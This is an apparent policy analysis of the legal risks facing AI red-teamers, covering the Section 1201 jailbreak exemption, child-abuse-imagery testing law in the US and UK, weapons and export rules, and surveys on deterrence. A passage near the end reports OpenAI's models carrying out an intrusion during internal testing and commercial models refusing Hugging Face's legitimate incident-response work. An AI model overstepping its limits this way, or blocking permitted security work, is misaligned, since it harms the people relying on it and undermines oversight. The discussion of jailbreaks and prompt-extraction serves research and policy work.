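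NTIA disagreed with the Register about using jailbreaks to extract a model's hidden instructions. It argued that this circumvents an access control, since the developer trained the model not to reveal them. This is the strongest case for applying Section 1201 to a prompt, because the instructions are an existing text that someone wrote and tried to keep hidden. The Register replied only that jailbreaking, as the researchers had described it, was unlikely to qualify as circumvention. Extraction is also riskier under the CFAA, so cautious researchers have reason to treat it separately from ordinary jailbreaks.

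### The evidence of deterrence

The researchers still had to show that fear of Section 1201 was stopping them. They cited *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks that left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because Baidu, Ernie's owner, suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. The Register accepted this as some evidence that account controls obstruct research. But *Masterkey* never said that its team would have evaded the suspensions if the law had allowed it, and it tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

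In another example, Midjourney banned Reid Southen after he reported that it reproduced copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees, but the Register saw no sign that the company had threatened a claim under Section 1201.

The Hacking Policy Council relied on the paper by Longpre and colleagues for its general claim of a chilling effect. The Register found no example in the paper of a project dropped because of Section 1201. She also used the paper against the researchers, because Longpre and colleagues had conceded that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions. She did not require lawsuits or threatening letters as proof, but she thought their complete absence mattered when a claim would probably fail anyway.

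NTIA read the same evidence more favorably to the researchers. It accepted their statements that Section 1201 worried them independently of the risk to their accounts. It also argued that terms of service could not account for the whole problem, because breaking a user agreement may carry a lighter penalty than breaking the statute. This is a fair answer to the opponents, since a researcher might well accept losing an account but not the risk of a federal claim. However, NTIA had no specific case of an abandoned project either.

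An exemption could also have reassured nervous university lawyers, whether or not the law applied. But the Register thought that exempting conduct that was probably lawful already could imply that similar conduct outside the exemption was illegal. She also worried that, because tests on other people's servers use expensive computing power, they might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

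The Register of Copyrights recommended refusal in October 2024, and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Because her authority is limited to Section 1201, she suggested that Congress might wish to act and that other agencies might have the authority to help. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told reporters that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research. She said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

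### What the refusal implies about need

The decision is good evidence that Section 1201 does not prevent people from testing chatbots through ordinary accounts, since supporters of the exemption had more than a year to produce an example and did not. It is much weaker evidence about whether researchers need other kinds of relief. The Register had no power over contracts, account closures or the CFAA, so harm from those sources counted against the petition, however serious it was. She found that companies' control of their platforms inhibits the research, which supports the case for a technical safe harbor.

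Some of her evidence can also be read differently. She noted that researchers work freely on Meta's models, which they can download and run themselves, and took this as a sign that Section 1201 was not obstructing that work. But Longpre and colleagues had made the observation to show that fear of suspension pushes independent testers towards open models and away from the commercial systems that most people use. Similarly, the published studies of ChatGPT that she listed do not show how many researchers never started.

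Although researchers did not win the exemption, they gained a detailed official opinion that the most common jailbreak methods are probably not circumvention. A university's lawyers can read it before they approve a project. However, the opinion does not bind courts, and the Register limited it to the techniques and evidence before her. No AI developer had joined the opposition, so the companies most likely to sue have not committed themselves to her view.

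Section 1201 is therefore a small risk for Project A, which studies jailbreaks through a paid account, unless the researcher extracts hidden instructions. An exemption would not have kept the account open. In Project C, an agent that breaks through a stranger's login page could violate Section 1201 as well as the CFAA. The existing security research exemption would not help, because it requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation. Copyright law is not relevant to Project B, which tests for child sexual abuse material.

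### Website defences in court and the 2027 cycle

Companies have since tried to use Section 1201 against automated access to websites. In 2025, Google sued SerpApi, which uses software to collect Google's search results and sells access to them. Reddit also sued SerpApi, the AI company Perplexity, and others over Reddit posts taken from those results. Techdirt, a technology news site critical of both suits, reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed Google's case but allowed the company to refile it.

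These suits matter to AI testers because many tests send thousands of automated queries. If courts treat a website's defences against bots as access controls, large-scale testing could become riskier than the Register thought in 2024. The dismissal makes that less likely for now, but the ruling allows another attempt, so the question remains largely unsettled. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, an October essay for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Stoltz (2026) argues that these laws burden researchers and journalists who need automated tools to make sense of the open web.

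The next round of exemptions is under way. On October 28, 2026, the Office announced that the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through a full review. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of December 7, 2026 for supporters' evidence, February 22, 2027 for opponents' submissions, and March 22, 2027 for replies.

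Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that the Register intends to renew the exemption for good-faith security research in its current form. Renewal would preserve a protection software researchers already use, along with the requirements that made it a poor fit for jailbreak research. In 2024, NTIA asked the Register to interpret "security flaw" broadly enough to include biased or discriminatory output. She declined, partly because nobody had formally requested a change to the security research exemption.

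Probably none of the ten new classes covers AI testing. Gayed's newsletter for investors names captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, none of which concerns AI testing, but it does not name all ten classes, so this is not conclusive. In the only passage on AI that he highlights from the notice, the Office confirms that the exemptions for text and data mining allow academics at nonprofit institutions to break digital locks when they compile data to train a model.

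## Tests whose output is itself illegal

Anti-hacking law, contract law and Section 1201 protect some kind of owner, who can agree not to object. The law on child sexual abuse material protects children, so a technology company cannot waive it. A developer that invites a charity to test whether its image model can produce such material may itself end up storing an illegal image.

### The federal offences in the United States

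Two federal statutes matter most to someone testing an image model. Section 2252A of the criminal code bans knowingly receiving, distributing or possessing child pornography. The definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor, and images altered to show an identifiable child. Section 1466A bans producing, receiving, distributing or possessing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, including drawings, and prosecutors need not prove that the child exists. A conviction for receiving an image under either section carries at least five years in prison. Both sections punish attempts, so in principle a tester could face a charge over a prompt that the model refused.

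Neither statute has an exception for research. Each has a defence to a charge of simple possession, but only for a person who had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody else see them. This defence suits somebody who comes across an image by accident but is useless to a tester who runs hundreds of prompts, keeps the results as evidence and shows them to the developer.

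Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, explains in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the Constitution protects some AI-generated abuse imagery as speech, but not, for example, faked pornographic pictures of teenage girls. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images, relying on an old Supreme Court decision about what people may keep at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. These protections are little help to testers, who work in offices and on company servers and cannot know before sending a prompt whether the resulting picture will resemble a real child.

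### How testers work around the law

In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Pfefferkorn says that red-teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs" against offenders who accept no such limits. The main workaround is to test separately for the capabilities a model would combine to produce abuse images, which a tester can do without making anything illegal. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, suggests treating a model as capable of producing such images if it can produce both a picture of a child and a picture of a naked adult.

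But the ingredients are a crude guide, because many image models can draw both. A developer needs to know whether its safeguards stop a determined user from combining them. Removing an ingredient from the training data may not prevent the combination. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose training data her team had filtered to remove about 94% of the examples of one concept, such as images of children. The model could still produce a combined image, such as a child wearing glasses.

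Thorn's other workaround is to rely on partners who may lawfully store and review the material. Its engineers build a model, send it out and wait for feedback, which slows each round of improvement. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, said Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. Here a named organisation with obvious expertise says that a particular body of law stops it from doing particular work. The Copyright Office looked for a statement like this in its inquiry into Section 1201 and never received one. But Thorn is only one organisation, and Mithani mentions no good-faith tester whom prosecutors have charged.

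AI companies disclose little about this testing. Several, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to Thorn's safety principles, which include red-teaming for abuse imagery. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how they do so legally.

### Proposals for an American defence

Some states have made exceptions for adversarial testing. Arkansas, for example, included one in its law on possessing abuse material. But a state cannot excuse a federal crime, so a tester in Arkansas must still comply with the stricter federal law.

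Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. Because offenders could pose as safety researchers, she suggests limiting immunity to people whom a company employs or has under contract. She considers other remedies weaker. A Justice Department comfort letter or a presidential executive order could be withdrawn at any time, and private agreements between prosecutors and individual companies would not scale. She has also met political resistance from people who see any such protection as a favour to Big Tech.

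The issue became more prominent around New Year 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people at users' request. One showed two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. Pfefferkorn responded with a New York Times op-ed, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. She argued that the law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users and that this "frightens companies" away from rigorous testing. Stanford HAI noted that she called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbor.

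Grok is not a very good example of the problem, though. A team could have used photographs of consenting adults to test whether the tool would undress people on request, without breaking any law on abuse material. Fear of legal consequences better explains gaps in testing at companies that already run every test they lawfully can.

### The British scheme for authorised testers

Britain's law on the images themselves is stricter than that of the United States, since it covers pictures of entirely invented children. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the two countries on this point. In Britain, having a "legitimate reason" is a defence to possessing an indecent photograph of a child. The High Court accepted in 2000 that genuine research could qualify, but advised courts to be sceptical. That defence does not apply to making an image,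 which is what a successful test does. A separate defence covers making one when necessary to prevent or investigate crime. A tester could try to rely on it, but would have to persuade a court afterwards.

The UK government evidently thought this was too uncertain. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested a model's ability to produce such material. Most have therefore used "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

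On November 12, 2025, ministers proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would give authorised testers a defence. An earlier version of the bill included a power to authorise tests of child abuse image generators. The amendment extended that power to other material, including extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Later that month, Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

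The bill became law on April 29, 2026, as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, make regulations that give authorised people a defence. The defence can cover activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology was made for creating prohibited material or could be used to create it. Section 112 lists the offences the defence can apply to, including making and possessing indecent images of children and publishing obscene articles. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) summarises the Act's provisions on technology and sexual offences.

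Both sections came into force on June 29, 2026, but they protect nobody until ministers make the regulations and Parliament approves them. As of early December, the government does not appear to have made any, so British testers still have no new defence over a year after the announcement.

The Act does not specify which types of organisation will qualify. The UK Government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. AISI expects "a small number of organisations" to qualify. It lists academics among the experts the government will consult about the safeguards, but not among its examples of likely testers.

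Most of the conditions are also undecided. The regulations may let ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, charge fees to recover their costs and create offences for breaches, punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office are to design safeguards that prevent leaks, define what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. Parliament must approve the regulations, but it will have no say in individual authorisations, which the Home Office describes as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". A committee of the Scottish Parliament asked the Scottish and UK governments about the new power in early 2026.

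In the meantime, a new offence in the same Act could make matters worse for researchers. Under section 72, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a child abuse image-generator will face up to five years in prison. The UK Government promises in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is for offenders who optimise models to produce abuse material. But a safety researcher might also adapt a model in that way, to learn how easily its protections can be removed. The offence has defences for Ofcom (the communications regulator), the intelligence agencies and people acting to prevent or investigate crime, but none for research itself. It was not yet in force in August 2026. If it takes effect before the testing regulations do, such a researcher will have to prove that the purpose was to prevent crime.

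German law raises a similar concern about publishing models. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) considers whether a researcher who releases a model could be liable for abuse images that others make with it.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The main criticism of the British scheme was that testing is optional. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the proposal but said developers should have to test their models. A legal defence helps companies that already want to look for the problem but gives careless ones no reason to start.

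In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models, warning that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports this as a position on frontier models in general, so it does not rule out a narrower duty to test for abuse imagery. That duty would be easier to defend, since few companies would threaten to leave a country over it.

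A duty to test would also be hard to write. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns that a company that finds more harmful outputs than its rivals may have tested more widely or detected them better. A rule that punished high numbers would therefore reward lazy testing. Without a working defence, the duty would also require companies to do something that might be a crime, so the regulations have to come first.

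Testing also has limited benefits, whether or not it is optional. Many offenders run open models on their own machines and retrain them with abuse images, which AISI acknowledges pre-release checks cannot fully prevent. IWF figures show a serious problem but do not measure how much of it comes from commercial services that better testing could fix. Its reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 over the same period, although those in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

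### Nuclear, biological and export-control law

A model's answer to a test can also create a legal problem under weapons law, but this is less common because most weapons law regulates materials or what people do with information, not the existence of an answer.

Restricted nuclear data is the closest parallel. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it is created, unless the government declassifies it. On the government's reading, this includes information that a private person works out without access to secrets. Courts have barely tested that claim. In 1979 the government obtained an order against a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after others published similar material. It is unsettled whether the Act covers a chatbot's answer. Testers without a security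 clearance also cannot tell whether an alarming answer is correct, and experts with a clearance may not be free to tell them.

Biological rules leave testers more room. American laboratories must register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the main biological weapons offence concerns the agents themselves. A tester may therefore ask a model about a pathogen but needs permission to check the answer in a laboratory. A separate federal law bans spreading instructions for weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends a violent crime or knows that the recipient does. A good-faith tester who reports privately to the developer has neither that intent nor that knowledge, though posting the full answer online would be unwise for other reasons.

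Under export controls, sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so a university team with overseas students could break the rules just by circulating a transcript. Published information is exempt, but it is unclear whether that includes information any customer can get from a chatbot with a cleverly worded question. Export controls can also apply to a model itself, as the June 2026 controls on frontier cyber models did.

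Developers mostly deal with these limits by working with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US government's AI institute access to new models before release. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and helped the company build a filter for dangerous questions. Officials can lawfully see both the secret information and the model's answer. An open safe harbor would suit this work badly because testers who do not know what is secret cannot be relied on to protect it.

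### How wide the relief should be

The case for some formal relief is stronger for tests whose output is illegal than for ordinary jailbreak research. A developer can make Project A, the study of chatbot jailbreaks, almost entirely safe legally with a written promise, but no company can do that for tests that produce abuse images, and developers can't learn what they most need to know from the substitutes. The British government has accepted this in an official document, and Thorn has described work that it does not do because of the law.

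The relief need not be open to everyone. Many of these images use the face of a real child, who is harmed again if a copy leaks. Each additional tester adds to that risk and gives offenders another tester to impersonate. The usual argument for admitting thousands of independent researchers is that they will think of attacks nobody else has tried, but it is weaker here. Researchers can find most ways of getting past an image model's safeguards through lawful requests, such as asking for adult nudity on a service that forbids it, and can report them without making an illegal picture. A few trusted teams can then check whether the same methods work for abuse material.

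British law has a wider exception for terrorist material. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information useful to terrorists, but academic research counts as a reasonable excuse. Parliament has therefore been willing to exempt research on dangerous material, but the cases differ. A bomb manual does not depict a victim, and a scholar usually studies an existing document, whereas an AI tester creates new abuse images.

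Authorising a few bodies is therefore probably enough, provided that some are independent of the developers. If ministers authorise only developers, companies will check their own products and decide what to disclose. Pfefferkorn's proposal has the same weakness, because a company that would rather not know what its model can produce can decline to hire anyone to test it. The British Act allows ministers to authorise an independent charity or university, but it does not require them to do so, and it does not require anyone to publish results.

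### Project B in both countries

In the United States, the child-protection group in Project B has no federal protection, even with the developer's full support. It can test for the ingredients, or work through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which Mithani describes as the only group with federal authorisation to handle abuse material. Under Pfefferkorn's proposed safe harbor, it could do the full test, but only as a tester under contract to the developer, and therefore dependent on it.

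In Britain, ministers have said they want to authorise this sort of organisation, and the group would not need to work for the developer. Once regulations exist, it could apply, pay any fee and test under the conditions set. In practice, it would still need the developer's permission, because the list of offences in section 112 does not include those in the Computer Misuse Act. An authorised group that broke through a model's safeguards against the company's wishes could have a defence to charges over the image, but not to charges over the access.

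Location may be a bigger obstacle. Many leading image models run on servers in the United States. If the group sends its prompts from London, an American computer makes the picture and transmits it abroad, and a British minister's authorisation does not bind an American prosecutor. The developer would also have reason to worry about its own liability. It would be safer for the developer to give the group a copy of the model to run on secure machines in Britain, but companies may be reluctant to hand over their most valuable products.

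Reporting the result is easier because the group can describe the weakness in words without sending the images to the developer, which would need its own authorisation to receive them.

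## Case reports and surveys on whether researchers are deterred

Thorn's admission that legal uncertainty keeps it from some red-teaming is unusually direct evidence of deterrence. Most other evidence comes from researchers who went ahead with their tests, disputes over social media research, and surveys of people who look for flaws in ordinary software. It is good evidence that AI companies close researchers' accounts and that researchers worry about this, but weaker evidence that the law itself deters them, partly because nobody appears to have sued or prosecuted a good-faith AI tester.

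### Closed accounts and opaque appeals

The 2024 safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues is still the main source on AI testing. Its 23 authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest work, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many suspensions there were, what the researchers had typed, or whether they got their accounts back.

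The exception is Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper and is the artist whose bans the Register of Copyrights considered. Lost subscription fees quickly reach hundreds of dollars in a case like this, and opening a new account is hard because the bans extend to credit cards and email addresses. Southen still finished the project, so his case is good evidence that a company can obstruct a test, but not that researchers give up.

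Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Read literally, this applies to infringers, not testers. But Southen's test involved requesting pictures that might infringe copyright, so anyone repeating it would have to trust Midjourney not to treat them as an infringer.

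Researchers who lose an account may have no way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers and found an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their rules. These findings describe policies in early 2024, some of which have since changed.

The paper's broader claims about deterrence come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers reportedly wait until someone else has tested a system without trouble, then use similar methods. Others study harmful text but avoid images or software tools, which they expect to cause more offence, or share their results only with a few close contacts. These accounts are specific and believable, and come from people who know the field well. But the authors did not use a fixed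 set of questions or count the answers, and they were arguing for a reform that would benefit them.

In the open letter that accompanied the paper, more than 350 people asked AI companies for legal and technical protection. Longpre and colleagues describe the signatories as researchers, practitioners and advocates. The number of signatures shows that the concern is common among people who follow the subject, but it is unclear how many signatories had abandoned a project, because they were not asked.

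Some companies have since made their rules stricter. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported in December that Reddit had closed its forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks, citing a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. X, the social network that hosts the chatbot Grok, announced terms that from January 15, 2026 would forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls. The Reddit forum was mostly a place for hobbyists to swap tricks, so its closure is weak evidence about effects on research. X's terms are more relevant because they forbid the methods a good-faith tester would use.

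### Disputes over social media research

Longpre and colleagues fear that AI companies will treat outside researchers as social media companies have. One of the best-known disputes involved the Ad Observatory at New York University, whose volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter in October 2020. In August 2021 it closed their accounts, which cut off their access to its research tools, but did not sue.

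The project could continue to some extent because the volunteers' browsers still collected advertisements. AI testers are more vulnerable because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, most leading models require an account, and their answers are not publicly visible as social media posts are. A developer can therefore end the research by closing the account.

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate speech. CCDH had used software to collect posts from X and had published reports that criticised the company. X accused it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Courthouse News. The claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

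A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that the First Amendment protected the group's work. X appealed. At the Ninth Circuit hearing on September 30, 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the non-profits X had sued could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December.

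The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which supported CCDH in court, argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover money for harm to their reputation. A developer suing over a published jailbreak would have much the same problem as X, because its main loss would probably be bad publicity. If the Ninth Circuit affirms the dismissal on that ground, it will weaken the contract claims that currently pose the clearest legal risk to jailbreak researchers.

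But even a defendant that wins can spend heavily on its defense. X has also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had stopped X from pursuing related suits in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). A small research group could reasonably fear that expense even if its lawyers expected to win.

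These disputes show what a determined company can do to its critics. They are weak evidence of how AI developers will act, since most of the court cases come from one unusually litigious owner, Elon Musk, who also controls the developer of Grok.

### No known case against a good-faith AI tester

xAI, which makes Grok, brought the closest thing to such a case in August 2026. It sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, for using Grok to create child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what* describes this as apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output.

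Harwood is not a researcher. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors, and xAI accuses him of altering photographs of real people without their consent. But xAI also alleges conduct familiar to jailbreak testers, saying that he opened several accounts under false identities and kept rewording requests after Grok refused them. If the court treats persistent rewording as a breach in itself, another developer could cite the decision against a researcher. A ruling based on the illegal images would be much less worrying for researchers.

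OpenAI's accusation that the *New York Times* "hacked" ChatGPT has had little visible effect on the newspaper's copyright suit. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the newspaper filed its third amended complaint in August 2026. But a newspaper with experienced lawyers is hard to intimidate, and a graduate student might have reacted differently.

Security researchers can also face claims over what they publish. In March 2026 the videoconferencing company MeetingTV sued Koi Security, which had linked MeetingTV's websites to a Chinese hacking operation. MeetingTV blames the link on a finding that it says an AI system made up, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026). A safe harbor for testing would not cover this dispute, and probably should not, because it concerns the accuracy of what Koi published.

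The absence of lawsuits against AI testers does not necessarily mean that developers tolerate them, since closing an account is easier than suing and a suit would probably recover little. For the same reasons, a researcher who behaves responsibly has little cause to expect a lawsuit. Thousands of people have tried to jailbreak chatbots since late 2022, many of them publicly and under their own names, so developers have had many opportunities to sue someone as a warning to others.

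A report can have serious consequences even if nobody makes a claim against the tester. In June 2026, Amazon found a jailbreak that let Anthropic's Fable 5 write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a software flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised concerns with the Trump administration, which restricted access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic asked an experienced security researcher to help assess Amazon's findings, and the administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

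Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions. Some feared that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Amazon is not a typical independent tester, so the episode does not show that outsiders have stopped reporting jailbreaks. But someone who finds a jailbreak may now worry that officials will overreact, and a promise not to sue would not address that worry.

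### What software researchers have said in surveys

Software security has better data. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* presents a survey by a working group that the agency convened in 2015. About a year later, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, tried to separate fear of legal action from experience of it. In the most recent survey, reported in *Under Pressure* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger "Dissent Doe" and the journalist Zack Whittaker asked researchers and reporters about threats from lawyers and from criminals.

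| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2016 | 414 people who find software flaws | Reasons for hesitating to report a flaw already found | 60% chose concern about a threat of legal action |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 security researchers | Whether legal concerns had led them not to study a target | 38% agreed |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | The same 110 | Whether anyone had threatened or sued them over their research | 22% had received threats; two people had been sued |
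| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | Whether fear of threats had affected their work | 44% said yes |

In a survey by NTIA's working group, 60% of respondents said fear of legal action might make them hesitate to report a flaw they had already found. They could choose as many reasons as they liked. Campaigners often cite this figure, but it doesn't measure abandoned research. When disclosing flaws, 92% said they generally coordinated with the company or a third party, while 4% typically kept their findings to themselves. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might change how people disclosed.

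Gamero-Garrido and colleagues came closer to measuring deterrence. Their survey listed legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for avoiding a target, such as a lack of data or computing equipment, so that respondents would not guess its purpose. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. About half said they had feared legal action at some point, and about a quarter of all respondents had changed or dropped a project as a result.

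Respondents gave examples of these losses in their written answers. One "destroyed my notes, and did something else", and another "sat on a vuln for a decade". But the survey's numbers are less precise than they look, because some respondents must have interpreted the questions differently. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target.

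In this sample, about twelve people had received a threat for each person sued. If AI companies behave similarly, they could have sent a fair number of private warnings without suing anyone. The comparison is rough because it depends on two lawsuits, but it shows why court records are a poor measure of intimidation.

Doe and Whittaker found that just over half of the researchers in their survey had received a legal threat. This does not show that threats have become more common since 2017, because they announced the survey as being about threats, which may have attracted people who had received them. The more informative finding is that 63% of the researchers who had received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. The 44% figure in the table includes fear of criminals, some of whom had threatened respondents with violence, so it overstates the effect of the law.

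All three surveys reached people who were already active in the field. NTIA's working group recruited through the press, social media and personal contacts, and said it expected a biased sample. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues wrote to 1,369 people who had posted on mailing lists about software vulnerabilities, and only 158 opened the survey. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, which would make the surveys overstate deterrence. But the surveys also missed people who had left the field or never entered it, which would make them understate it, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

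In an experiment that was also part of the 2017 study, four established researchers asked 75 companies for permission to test their products. Among the 53 requests analysed, the two academics received permission from 13 of 33 companies, and the two independent researchers from 2 of 20. With only four people asking, personal reputation could explain part of the gap, but the gap fits the concern that unaffiliated testers have the weakest position.

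Three other researchers withdrew before the experiment began, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies that worked with them or helped fund their projects. A statutory exemption would not have reassured them, because a company can stop funding a researcher without a legal reason.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also interviewed security researchers about legal risk. In April 2018 it published a statement from more than fifty experts, reproduced in CircleID's *Experts Urge Support for Security Researchers, Call a Stop to Intimidation Efforts* (2018). The experts wrote that fear of legal retribution makes researchers hesitate to report flaws and encourages them to publish anonymously instead. Several respondents to the 2017 survey described doing this. But the statement is advocacy and doesn't estimate how often it happens.

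No comparable survey of AI evaluators appears to exist, and the software results may not apply to them. The two older surveys predate *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, when researchers had more reason to fear the CFAA. Many software researchers also study products they have bought and can keep, whereas AI testers depend on continued access to a company's servers. Losing an account is therefore probably a bigger threat to AI testers than to software researchers, and legal action a smaller one.

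### The refusals at Hugging Face

Sometimes a model's safeguards obstruct security work. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating the intrusion that OpenAI's models had carried out during internal testing, though it did not yet know who was responsible. It wanted AI systems to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events that the attacker had left, which meant giving them large quantities of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the safeguards on commercial models blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

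Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and finished an analysis in hours that would usually have taken days. The company still lost time during an emergency, and a smaller organisation might not have had the equipment to run a substitute.

An exemption from anti-hacking law would not have helped, because nobody was threatening Hugging Face with legal action. A technical safe harbor that only protected the company's account would also have been little use, since the filters would still have refused the requests. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading developer offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. A legislature could require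 developers to offer one, but that would impose a duty on developers rather than give researchers legal relief.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The experience is only partly relevant to adversarial testing. A refusal is a useful result for someone studying whether a chatbot can resist jailbreaks, but it is an obstacle for researchers using a model to help attack another system or to analyse a large collection of attacks.

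### Published jailbreaks and projects nobody sees

The best evidence against widespread deterrence is the amount of jailbreak research published without reported trouble. Longpre and colleagues cite about twenty papers, nearly all from 2023, on subjects including attacks in less common languages, persuasion, automated red-teaming and retraining models to remove their safeguards. Several members of the group wrote some of those papers. The group also describes OpenAI's enforcement of its usage policy as "often lax".

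A long enough record without lawsuits puts an upper limit on the risk of being sued. Suppose that researchers had published 1,000 independent jailbreak studies and no developer had sued over any of them. One could then be 95% confident that the chance of a lawsuit was below 0.3% per study, using a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. This holds only if the next study resembles the earlier ones. The calculation also leaves out the projects that researchers considered too dangerous to try, which matter most for measuring deterrence.

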